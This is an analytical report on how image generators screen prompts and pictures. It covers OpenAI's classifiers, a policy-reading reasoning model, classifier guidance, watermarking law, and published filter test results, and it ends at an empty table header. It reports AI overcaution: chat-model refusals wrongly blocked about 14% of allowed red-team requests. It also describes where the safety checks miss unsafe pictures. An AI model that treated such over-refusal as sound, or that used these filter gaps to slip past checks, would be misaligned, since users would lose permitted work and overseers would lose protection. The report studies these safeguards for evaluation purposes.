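In 2023, OpenAI screened requests and finished pictures mainly with lists of forbidden words and with classifiers trained on labeled examples. Since 2025, it has also used a language model that is given a written policy and checks both against it. OpenAI has loosened one important rule. DALL·E 3 was meant to block all public figures, but 4o image generation allows adult public figures unless they opt out. The evidence on other companies is less complete and comes partly from tests of their products, which show behavior but not the written rules. California now requires hidden marks in AI-generated pictures, which help only if someone checks for them.

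### Checks on the user's words

In ChatGPT, the chat model checks requests first. OpenAI says that for 4o, it does this in both ChatGPT and the API. The model receives the whole conversation, so it can judge a request in context. For example, a request for a picture of a crying teenager is more concerning if the user has just described a plan to humiliate a classmate.

Text classifiers provide a second check. Those used for DALL·E 3 included OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags text likely to break the company's rules. Developers build conventional classifiers like this one from thousands of hand-picked examples of safe and unsafe content, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Such a classifier is fast and costs little to run, so a company can apply it to every request.

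Blocklists, which check the text for forbidden words or names, are simpler still. OpenAI compiled the DALL·E 3 lists from its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the results from early users. Lists work best for things with fixed names, such as living artists, and names can be added without retraining. However, a list ignores meaning, so one that contained a living painter's name could also block a request for a birthday card for someone else with that name.

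A service can also change a request instead of refusing it, so the user gets a different picture from the one they asked for. In a test prompt for a picture of Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, DALL·E 3's rewriting step replaced his name with "a political leader".

OpenAI has since changed the check that runs before a request reaches the image model. ChatGPT Images 2.0 used safety classifiers, whereas OpenAI says that in Images 2.5 a language model does the policy checks. Images 2.5 also examines an uploaded picture and the instruction together to catch malicious edits. For example, a holiday photo of a colleague and the instruction "add a police officer and handcuffs" are each harmless alone, but together they produce a fake arrest, which a filter could miss if it checked them separately.

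### Checks on uploaded photographs

For 4o, OpenAI compares every uploaded image with known child sexual abuse material, using a tool called Safer from the child-safety organization Thorn. If it confirms a match, it rejects the image, bans the account and reports the case to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Matching can find only known images, so OpenAI also uses a Thorn classifier to detect new ones in both uploads and generated pictures.

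When OpenAI launched 4o image generation in March 2025, it did not let users edit realistic pictures of children, although they could still generate a realistic child from a text description, subject to its other rules. To enforce the editing ban, another classifier labeled each upload as containing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child was supposed to get the "child" label, so the ban also covered most family portraits.

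It is often hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old in a photo. OpenAI deliberately set the classifier to label doubtful cases "child". It published these results from a test on nearly 4,000 images:

| Category | Images in the category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

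A recall of 0.97 means that the classifier identified about 1,080 of the 1,113 pictures of children and missed about 33. A precision of 0.80 means that about 270 of the roughly 1,350 pictures it labeled "child" were labeled wrongly.

The classifier correctly labeled about 713 of the 919 adults, so it can have labeled at most about 206 adults as "child". The other mistaken "child" labels, at least 60 or so, must have gone to pictures without a photorealistic person, such as drawings.

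The trade-off seems reasonable for this purpose, because a false alarm only stops an adult from editing a harmless photo, while a miss could let someone alter a picture of a real child. But the false alarms affect adults who look young, and OpenAI did not report whether the classifier misjudged women more often than men, or some ethnic groups more often than others.

False alarms probably made up a larger share of the classifier's "child" labels in everyday use than in the test, where more than a quarter of the images showed children. The classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of the other test images. If only 50 of every 1,000 real uploads showed a child and the error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 89 other pictures. Its recall would still be 97%, but only about 35% of its "child" labels would be correct.

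### The classifier for finished pictures

DALL·E 3, which is no longer in use, ran every finished picture through a classifier for nudity or sexual imagery ("racy" content, in OpenAI's terms). OpenAI described in unusual detail how it built this classifier.

It had two parts. The first, a model called CLIP that links pictures with text, turned each picture into a list of numbers describing its content. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged and trained only the second part, a small model that converted those numbers into a safety score.

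Getting accurate labels was the hard part. OpenAI first labeled the training pictures automatically, based on the prompts that had produced them. If its text filter flagged a prompt as unsafe, every picture from that prompt was labeled unsafe. This saved a lot of work, but an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture, so many labels were wrong and the classifier learned those errors.

OpenAI used a Microsoft image-analysis service to score how likely each picture was to be racy, because checking every picture by hand would have taken too long. OpenAI found the service's yes-or-no answers too unreliable. It ranked the pictures by score, had people check a sample of 1,024, and used the results to choose a threshold for relabeling the whole collection.

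Another problem was that some pictures were harmless except for one small area. A classifier that responds to the overall impression of a scene can easily miss this, so OpenAI made composite pictures to train it:

1. It selected 100,000 racy pictures and 100,000 harmless ones, choosing those whose labels an earlier classifier most strongly supported.
2. In each harmless picture, it replaced a random area, a fifth of the whole, with a racy picture. The result counted as racy.
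3. It made a second copy of the same harmless picture and filled the same area with another harmless picture. This copy counted as harmless.

The third step kept the classifier from detecting only the pasted rectangle, which it could have learned to do if every composite had been racy. Because the training set included both racy and non-racy composites, only the rectangle's content distinguished them.

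The last change affected how the classifier examined a new picture. It had previously used only a square from the middle, which misses the edges of a wide or tall picture. The improved version scored three overlapping or adjacent squares and kept the worst score:

picture's score = max(score of first crop, score of middle crop, score of last crop)

OpenAI tested each version on 64 difficult racy pictures, many of which had only a small offending area. It measured false alarms on a separate test set. The changes in this table are cumulative:

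| Version | Difficult pictures caught, out of 64 | False alarms on the other test |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1 (1.6%) | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 (10.9%) | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 24 (37.5%) | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 31 (48.4%) | 10.6% |
| Composite pictures | 41 (64.1%) | 10.4% |
| Three crops instead of one | 50 (78.1%) | 10.4% |

Cleaning the labels helped most, adding 17 pictures, compared with 10 for the composites and 9 for the extra crops. The classifier's false alarm rate fell by more than half, so it did not improve simply by flagging more of everything. On a third test, with pictures from an early trial of DALL·E 3, detection rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. The composites made no difference there, which suggests they helped mainly with small offending areas.

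Sixty-four pictures is a small sample, and the final version still missed 14 of them. It is also unclear whether the extra crops cause more false alarms. The false alarm rate did not change when OpenAI added them, probably because the test pictures were square, which would make all three crops identical. If so, the test did not measure false alarms on wide pictures, where the extra crops matter.

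### Steering a second attempt

Blocking an image is a poor response when the user asked for something innocent, because it penalizes the user for the model's error. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, such as one for a person having a picnic in a park. OpenAI saw this in pictures of both men and women, but particularly women.

OpenAI instead had DALL·E 3 generate the image again, with the classifier steering the denoising away from sexual imagery. This method adapts classifier guidance, a technique Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol introduced in 2021.

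Classifier guidance adjusts the network's noise prediction at each step. OpenAI did not publish its formula for DALL·E 3, but the standard method, adapted to this case, would be:

guided noise = predicted noise − s × b × gradient of log P(acceptable | canvas)

Here b is the proportion of noise in the canvas, as in the training formula for diffusion, and s sets the strength of the steering. P(acceptable | canvas) is the classifier's estimated probability that the picture is acceptable. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise this probability fastest. When the program removes the guided noise instead of the original prediction, the canvas moves slightly in that direction. Over many steps, these small changes can produce a different picture of the same picnic.

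The classifier has to work on an image that is still mostly noise. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images for this reason. OpenAI had built its own classifier for finished images and did not explain how it adapted it to noisy ones.

OpenAI reported that the launch version of DALL·E 3 produced unintended racy pictures 0.7% of the time on prompts chosen to provoke them. It is unclear how much guidance contributed to this result, because OpenAI gave no earlier rate for comparison and the launch version had other new safeguards. The second attempt takes extra time and computation, and OpenAI was still adjusting its thresholds to avoid making pictures worse.

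### A model that reads the policy

Developers train a conventional classifier only on examples that people have labeled according to the filter's rules. If the rules change, developers have to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

In March 2025, OpenAI added a different kind of check that uses a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the model was trained to apply safety rules written by people, and OpenAI used it during development to find and fix ambiguities in those rules. In the finished service, a version that could also interpret pictures checked each image after 4o generated it.

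OpenAI explained the approach more fully in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The downloadable models take two inputs, a written policy and the content to judge. They produce a decision and the reasoning behind it, which a developer can read. The following table compares this with a conventional classifier:

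| | Conventional classifier | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| What developers supply | Thousands of labeled examples | A written policy |
| How they change a rule | Collect new labels and retrain | Edit the policy |
| Output | Usually a score or a category | A decision with written reasoning |
| Speed and cost | Fast and cheap | Slower and more expensive |
| Best suited to | Stable categories with plenty of examples | New or subtle risks with few examples |

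OpenAI also trained Safety Reasoner on examples, rewarding it for reaching the same decisions as human experts. But the model learned to work from a policy to a decision, so that it could apply a policy it had not seen before.

Using a reasoning model to apply written rules should help most when the rules depend on context. Under the 4o rules, users could generate hateful symbols for critical, educational or neutral purposes if the image did not clearly praise an extremist agenda. A swastika could therefore appear in an illustration of a museum exhibit but not on a recruitment poster. A classifier trained to detect swastikas would flag both, and teaching it the distinction would take many examples of each, whereas a reasoning model can start from the written rule.

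OpenAI can add new screening rules, as it did for biological risk. Before releasing Images 2.0 in April 2026, the company tried to make it produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. An expert on biological weapons judged a few of them accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI then adapted its existing biological safety policy to images and had the reasoning model apply it to everything that entered or left the image tool. It tested that model on 772 pictures in this risk category. OpenAI kept the safeguard for Images 2.5 as a precaution, even though the new models tested below its threshold for high biological risk.

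The reasoning model also has a larger role than it did in 2025. In the 4o addendum, OpenAI describes it checking finished images, while text and image classifiers checked the prompts. In Images 2.0 and 2.5, it also checks the image tool's inputs. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says it trained the model to consider the intent behind the prompt.

Safety reasoning can take a lot of computation, as much as 16% of the total in some launches, according to OpenAI. To save time, the company sometimes lets the reasoning model finish its review after the user has received a response, and steps in later if there is a problem. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it has also used a small classifier to select the relevant content, so the reasoning model reviews only that.

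Such a two-stage filter can't catch anything that the first stage misses. Its overall recall is:

recall of both stages = recall of first stage × recall of second stage on what it receives

If the small classifier sends 99% of the harmful content to the reasoning model, which recognizes 95% of that, the two together catch about 94%. The first stage therefore needs very high recall, even if it also sends on a lot of harmless content. OpenAI describes the monitor in Images 2.0 and 2.5 as checking all inputs, which would avoid missing harmful content at the first stage.

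OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard. Its published comparisons of the two approaches used text, so they don't establish which is better at judging images. It makes sense to use both, as OpenAI did for 4o by running specialized classifiers for child sexual abuse material alongside the reasoning model.

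Flexible policies make a service harder to study. OpenAI often starts a new product with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. It can do this by editing a policy, so the filter can change while the image model and its name stay the same. A tester who repeats a prompt a month later may get a different result only because the filter changed.

### What the rules forbid

The OpenAI rules have changed considerably between versions. This table covers five subjects on which image services need a policy, based on OpenAI's system cards:

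| Subject | DALL·E 3, October 2023 | 4o image generation, March 2025 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, April and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Filters for nudity and sexual imagery | No erotic imagery; extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes | Filters for sexual content; sexual deepfakes forbidden |
| Minors | No separate rule in the card | No edits to realistic pictures of children; realistic children allowed from text | Extra evaluations for risks involving minors; rule on edits not stated |
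| Public figures | All blocked | Adults allowed unless they opt out; realistic pictures of minors blocked | Convincing deepfakes of real people forbidden; opt-out not mentioned |
| Living artists | Requests for their style refused | Requests for their style refused | Not mentioned |
| Elections | No separate rule in the card | No separate rule in the card | Political deepfakes forbidden |

OpenAI's general policies apply to all its services, so it may prohibit something even if a card has no rule against it. *Usage policies* forbids child sexual abuse material, whether or not AI made any part of it. *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* extends the rules on minors to developers who build on OpenAI's models. Their products must not produce sexually explicit or suggestive content if they are aimed at minors.

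OpenAI took a strict approach to public figures in DALL·E 3 because of an early trial. Among more than 100,000 requests, it found about 3,500 pictures containing public figures, or less than 2.6%. Some appeared when the user had not named anyone but had asked for, say, "a famous pop-star". A blocklist of names could not have prevented those, so OpenAI combined a longer list with refusals by the chat model, rewritten prompts and a classifier that checked finished pictures for public figures.

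For 4o, OpenAI stopped trying to block all images of adult public figures. It still tried to block harmful ones, including erotic, hateful and some violent images, and it let public figures ask not to be depicted at all. The company argued that this would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

Another reason was that OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" to deserve protection, according to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post on the blog reservoirsamples by Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behavior at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that Jang also objected more generally to employees of AI companies deciding what people may create.

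This is a fair objection to a blocklist. Any list of public figures needs a cutoff, perhaps between a national politician and a local councilor, and it also blocks harmless political cartoons. But an opt-out relies on the people depicted to learn that the service exists and fill in a form, possibly after someone has already made a damaging picture. It is also unclear how well the opt-out works, since OpenAI would still have to recognize the person in pictures when the request didn't name them.

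People who are not famous are protected by a consent rule. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* forbids users to edit pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. A filter can't determine from a photo whether the person agreed, so the rule depends partly on users' honesty. Filters can, however, apply stricter limits whenever a real person is involved, and OpenAI says it did this for 4o, especially for nudity and graphic violence.

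OpenAI had both DALL·E 3 and 4o refuse requests for the style of a living artist, citing concerns among artists. The rule applies when the request names the artist. It doesn't cover dead artists, so DALL·E 3 would draw a cat inspired by Picasso.

Adobe has a broader rule for AI-generated pictures that people submit to its stock-image marketplace. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars contributors from using the names of artists, real people or fictional characters in their prompts, as well as phrases such as "in the style of". The basic rule makes no exception for dead artists. The policy controls what people can sell through the marketplace and does not establish which prompts Adobe's own generator, Firefly, will accept.

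**Elections.** The best evidence comes from tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false election claims in text, but every image, video and audio tool the researchers tested produced convincing false content. Companies therefore can't assume that rules that work for text also work for images.

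By October 2026, ChatGPT consistently responded to election prompts in tests by drawing cartoons instead of realistic scenes, which it had not always done earlier in the year. Runway, best known for AI video, produced a scene of someone tampering with mail but left out the ballots. Ahmed found that such partial refusals offered little protection and suggested that outright refusal might sometimes be better. A cartoon seems safer than a nearly complete fake, because few people would mistake it for a photograph.

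The testers received this reply from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI: "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." The reply is weak evidence of xAI's policy, since chatbots can misstate their own rules. The policy itself, together with tests of whether the service follows it, would be better evidence.

**Settings for developers.** Rules can also differ between apps that use the same model. In 2025, Google's API for Imagen let developers exclude people from pictures, allow only adults, or allow both adults and children, though Google restricted who could choose the last option. Developers could also set how readily the safety filter blocked pictures. Google has since replaced Imagen with its Gemini image models, and the old settings may not apply to them. A test of one app would still measure the developer's choices as well as Google's.

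This evidence is too uneven to rank the companies by strictness. It covers only parts of the policies of Google, Adobe and xAI, and does not show what Amazon, Microsoft or Midjourney forbid on any of the five subjects. Microsoft has offered DALL·E 3 in its own products but may not have used OpenAI's rules, because a company can put its own filters around another company's model.

### Marks on the finished picture

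Filters can't stop every harmful picture, and many pictures are harmful only because people believe they are real. A provenance mark lets people check where a picture came from, though it doesn't stop anyone from making or sharing it.

OpenAI has added more ways to identify its images over time. In March 2025, every 4o image carried C2PA metadata, and OpenAI had an internal search tool for identifying images from its model. Images 2.0 added an invisible watermark. For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses the SynthID watermark in ChatGPT, the API and its coding product Codex.

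C2PA metadata can hold detailed information, and a digital signature lets a tool check whether anyone has altered the record. But the metadata is separate from the pixels and can be lost when a website converts the file. A watermark is part of the pixels, so it can survive that loss, although it typically holds less information. If a tool finds neither, the picture could still be AI-generated, for example by a system that adds no marks.

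California has made some of this compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. As Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains, the act at first covered generators with more than a million monthly users that were publicly available in the state. Their providers had to do three things:

1. Put a hidden mark in every AI-generated image, video or audio file.
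2. Offer users the option of a visible mark.
3. Provide a free public tool that checks whether content came from their system.

Providers could face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. State authorities enforce the act, and individuals can't sue under it.

The legislature changed these rules less than two months later with SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. The bill removed the user threshold, so the act now covers small providers too. It also dropped the requirement to offer a visible mark, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The bill's text (CalMatters, 2026) includes a finding that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust, which may explain why it dropped that requirement.

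The hidden mark must state the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It must also record whether the system created the picture or altered an existing one. The mark can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. It must be extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Small changes such as cropping or adjusting the brightness don't count as AI alterations that need a mark.

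The version information could help researchers identify which model made a particular picture. It would be less useful for detecting filter changes, because a company can change its filters without giving the image model a new version number.

When the Brennan Center repeated its tests in October 2026, pictures from Google's Gemini no longer had the visible watermark they carried in the spring. There is no evidence that SB 1000 caused the change. Even the original act required only that users have the option of a visible mark.

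Hidden marks are little help to someone who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real. In the Brennan Center's earlier tests, most chatbots gave wrong answers, even about pictures they had generated themselves. They still failed after the act took effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, says this is because most chatbots don't look for the marks. The act requires providers to offer a verification tool, but it can be a separate website or a third party's service, and users who don't know about it may trust the chatbot's guess instead.

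Social media companies may soon do more of the checking. Under the version of the act that took effect in August, large online platforms must start detecting provenance data in January 2027 and show it clearly to users. From January 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let people include similar information in what they record. Viewers could then look for evidence that a picture came from a camera, as well as evidence that it came from an AI system.

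## What the companies' own filter tests show

OpenAI and Amazon have published figures on how often their filters fail in tests, while Google and Microsoft mostly describe their tests without giving rates. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that unsafe pictures got through on 1.09% to 1.41% of prompts written to provoke them. Those rates are for the whole system, so they reflect the image model's tendency to draw something harmless as well as the filters' performance. OpenAI reported how often its system refused harmless requests in March 2025, but not in its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5.

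### Safety and over-refusal

A filter's safety rate means little without a measure of how often it wrongly refuses requests, because a filter that blocked every request would never release a harmful picture. Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) notes that such a policy might count as "non-violative" but would obviously fail users.

OpenAI gave both for 4o image generation. One is the rate at which the system avoided producing content that the rules forbid. The other is the rate at which it avoided refusing requests that the rules allow. OpenAI used three sets of prompts. Outside red teamers wrote the first, using whatever tricks they liked, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. OpenAI generated the second set from its written policies, and designed the third to resemble real use. It tested each set with the filters alone, then with the chat model's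 refusals as well:

| Test prompts | Safeguards | Safe results | Allowed requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red team | Filters only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Human red team | Filters and chat model | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic | Filters only | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Synthetic | Filters and chat model | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Resembling real use | Filters only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Resembling real use | Filters and chat model | 93.2% | 99.3% |

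On the red-team prompts, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI doesn't say what these are percentages of. If the first rate covers forbidden requests and the second covers allowed ones, a test with 1,000 of each would have 16 fewer unsafe results and 85 more wrongful refusals, or about five more wrongful refusals for each unsafe result prevented.

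This trade-off varied by subject and was worst for violent, abusive and hateful imagery. On 1,266 human-written examples, the chat model raised the safe rate from 91.4% to 95.2%, but acceptance of allowed requests fell from 91.7% to 79.5%. OpenAI had said it wanted to be more permissive than DALL·E in borderline cases, such as violence in fiction, yet the full system wrongly refused about a fifth of the allowed requests. For erotic content, the chat model changed both rates less.

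Ordinary users were probably wrongly refused far less often, because many allowed requests in a red-team set come close to breaking the rules. On the prompts resembling real use, the full system wrongly refused 0.7%.

The safe rate on those prompts was the lowest of the three, although nobody had written them to defeat the filters. It seems unlikely that 7% of everyday pictures broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI drew the examples from across its safety categories, so the set may contain more risky requests than normal traffic does, or the rate may cover only forbidden requests.

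One of OpenAI's best results, a 99.9% safe rate for instructions for illegal activities, is based on only 25 human-written examples. A single failure in 25 would give 96%, so the 99.9% can't be a simple count, and OpenAI may have averaged several runs. Even with no failures in 25 tries, the true failure rate could be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. On the 309 examples in the synthetic test, the safe rate was 97.7%.

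### Two denominators for the same misses

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 differently in April 2026, generating 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which pictures broke the rules. It then determined which of those its prompt check and image check would have caught.

The grader found that 685 pictures broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught another 60, which left 27. Those 27 are 0.9% of all the pictures but 3.9% of the ones that broke the rules. OpenAI also tested thinking mode, in which the system reasons about the prompt first:

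| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Misses as a share of rule-breaking pictures | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| OpenAI's "safe output" rate | 99.1% | 99.2% |

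The two modes look almost identical on the last line, but the checks missed a rule-breaking picture about three times as often in thinking mode. The "safe output" rate hides this because the share of unsafe pictures that get through is a product of two numbers:

misses / all pictures = (rule-breaking pictures / all pictures) × (misses / rule-breaking pictures)

Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%

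Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so it made far fewer forbidden pictures. This almost exactly offset the checks' lower recall.

Recall may be lower in thinking mode because the model turned the most blatant requests into harmless pictures, leaving the subtle ones for the checks to catch, rather than because OpenAI gave the mode worse filters. The recall of the prompt check alone fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, which fits this explanation, though OpenAI does not analyze the cause.

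The gap between standard and thinking mode is unlikely to be due to chance. If each picture counts as a separate trial, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3% to 6% for standard mode and 10% to 16% for thinking mode. The real uncertainty is larger because OpenAI reran the same prompts to collect enough rule-breaking pictures in thinking mode, so several misses could come from one prompt.

The share of all pictures that are unsafe and get past the checks is the better guide to how many unsafe ones would reach people who sent these prompts. The share of rule-breaking pictures that the checks miss shows how much protection remains if the image model draws what a harmful prompt asks for. If users found a trick that made thinking mode draw forbidden pictures as often as standard mode does, and the checks still missed 12.5% of them, unsafe pictures would make up about 2.8% of the total, three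 times the rate in standard mode.

The figures also show how much a second check adds. In standard mode the prompt check caught 529 rule-breaking pictures, but the image check had caught 469 of those too. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, both would have missed about 20 pictures:

685 × (87 / 685) × (156 / 685) ≈ 20

They actually missed 27, so to some extent both missed the same pictures. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, close to the actual 58.

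The grader found the other 2,427 pictures acceptable. OpenAI counts them all as safe whether or not the checks would have blocked them, and it does not report how many they would have blocked. A filter that blocked everything would therefore score 100% on this test, and there is no way to calculate the real filter's precision.

The result also depends heavily on the grader. Ten judgments reduce random errors but not errors that all ten share. If the grader wrongly accepted 1% of those 2,427 pictures and the checks also let them through, there would be 24 more misses, nearly doubling the total.

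### Results for Images 2.5

In September 2026, OpenAI tested the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, and used Images 2.0 as a baseline. It sorted the result of each hostile prompt into one of three outcomes:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
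| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst showed a third fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI used a McNemar test, which compares two models on the same prompts and counts only those where their outcomes differ. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in unsafe pictures, either overall or in any policy area. The models may still differ in safety, because unsafe pictures are so rare that the test could easily miss a real difference.

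There is better evidence that, with the new models, a user who sends a borderline prompt is somewhat more likely to get a harmless picture instead of an error. Both models produced safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0 and had significantly fewer blocks.

Images 2.0 produced 1.64% unsafe pictures in this test, up from 0.9% in April. OpenAI does not explain the change, but it may have used different prompts, or the safeguards may have changed. It also counted outcomes differently, combining harmless and caught pictures into one "safe output" rate in April but separating safe pictures from blocked prompts in September. Comparing April's 0.9% for Images 2.0 with September's 1.09% for Images 2.5 therefore does not show that the newer model is less safe.

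The overall rate combines very different kinds of protection. These are some of the results for Sunburst, with a last column calculated from the other figures:

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked / (blocked + shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95.2% |
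| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% |

The last column would equal recall if every block stopped a picture that broke the rules. Some blocked prompts would probably have led to harmless pictures, so the true recall is likely lower.

For sexual content, the system relies almost entirely on blocking, which worked well in this test. For hate, the image model usually produced something acceptable without a block. Wrongdoing had the highest rate of unsafe pictures and the lowest figure in the last column. This may be because a picture with instructions for a crime can look like any other diagram, whereas nudity is usually easy to see.

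Some of these categories seem to be small. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but its percentages for extremism fit 39 prompts or a multiple of 39. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 2.56% of those prompts, and the new models showed none. If there were 39 prompts, the difference is one picture.

OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply to one fixed set of hostile prompts. A fixed set can become easier for the filters to handle over time as developers fix the weaknesses it reveals, while real attackers change their wording when a prompt fails. The rates also don't apply to ordinary traffic, where far fewer people try to break the rules.

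OpenAI reports that its extra monitor for biological risks has recall and precision comparable to those of its similar systems for text, but it gives no rates for either version.

### Amazon's figures

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes how often its image generators block harmful prompts and how often they accept harmless ones. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), a service card current as of July 2025, the service blocked 98.8% of about 3,000 prompts that asked for harmful content. It accepted 98.1% of harmless prompts in each of two tests.

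The harmless prompts were easy for a filter to classify. The first test used strings of one to three words from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, and the second used common nouns and short phrases. A filter is less likely to wrongly block "red bus" than a paragraph describing a battle scene. The over-refusal rate is therefore probably higher than 1.9% for people who write longer prompts.

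In *Amazon Titan Image Generator*, its card for a model older than Nova Canvas, AWS says customers reported that the first version sometimes blocked harmless prompts. The second version accepted 91.6% of 100,000 prompts from MS-COCO captions, up from 86.5%, and 91.5% of common nouns and short phrases, up from 76.7%. Nova Canvas accepted a larger share of the short phrases, but AWS gives no result for it on full captions.

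AWS also tested Titan on harmless requests for people of specified ages, genders and skin colors, and the filters blocked 8% of the requests. AWS doesn't report whether the filters blocked requests for some groups more often than others, a difference that would skew who appears in the pictures.

The Titan card also shows how a strong figure can conceal a weak one. AWS reports that the safeguards "accurately block 96.7% of toxic content" in a set of about 2,000 samples, "with 78.9% recall". Unlike recall, accuracy also counts the harmless prompts:

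accuracy = (toxic prompts blocked + harmless prompts accepted) / all prompts

The recall figure means that the filter missed about a fifth of the toxic prompts. Its accuracy was still high because most of the prompts must have been harmless. An accuracy of 96.7% on 2,000 prompts means 66 errors, so if the filter missed 21.1% of the toxic prompts, there were at most about 313 of them. A filter that blocked nothing would then have been at least 84% accurate.

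AWS reports that Nova Canvas's safeguards "accurately block 98.1% of toxic content" in a set of about 3,000 samples, but gives no recall for that test. If 98.1% is also an accuracy figure, the recall could be much lower. The 98.8% result doesn't have this problem, because AWS describes it as a share of harmful prompts.

These results may now be mainly of historical interest. AWS's *Nova Canvas* listed 30 September 2026 as the model's end-of-life date.

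### Companies that give few or no figures

Google compares each version of Imagen with the one before it. The *Imagen 3* report found fewer policy violations with Imagen 3 than with Imagen 2, and Google reported that Imagen 4 performed "similar to or better than" Imagen 3 in safety tests during development. Google gives no violation rate for any of the three, so a reader can't tell whether violations fell from 10% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

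Google's testing may be thorough. For Imagen 3, the company used an automated classifier that judged the prompt and the picture together. The Imagen 3 report gives the example of the prompt "image of a pig", which is harmless on its own but offensive when paired with a picture of a person from a marginalized group. A team independent of the developers ran further tests on prompts that the developers could not use for training.

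The cards for the newer Gemini image models have even less on results. The Google DeepMind cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image list types of safety test, such as human red teaming, but no outcomes. Google DeepMind's June 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image compares the model's picture quality with that of eight others on 13 benchmarks, with error margins, but gives no safety rates and refers readers to the base language model's card for more on content safety.

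Microsoft has a red team attack its MAI-Image diffusion models before and after the developers add safeguards. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) covers eight categories of harm and reports that the number of findings, or weaknesses discovered, "decreased significantly". The remaining problems generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. These results help show how hard the system is to attack, but they don't show how often it fails, and Microsoft doesn't give the number of findings.

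Microsoft's later *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the same process but gives no results. The *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports safety "broadly consistent with the prior model version" but gives no figure for either version.

Adobe offers other companies' models alongside its own in Firefly. According to Adobe's *Security Fact Sheet*, the makers of those partner models are responsible for testing them for harm and bias, and Adobe does not validate what they report. It is unclear whether Adobe publishes filter results for its own models.

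The same is true of Midjourney and xAI. PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that the exact safeguards on the new "spicy" mode of xAI's generator, Grok Imagine, were unclear. Users found it difficult but possible to make videos with nudity, which suggests that some filter existed but doesn't show how often it failed.

| Company and product | Date | Published safety result | Test | Denominator | Over-refusal reported? |
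|---|---|---|---|---|---|
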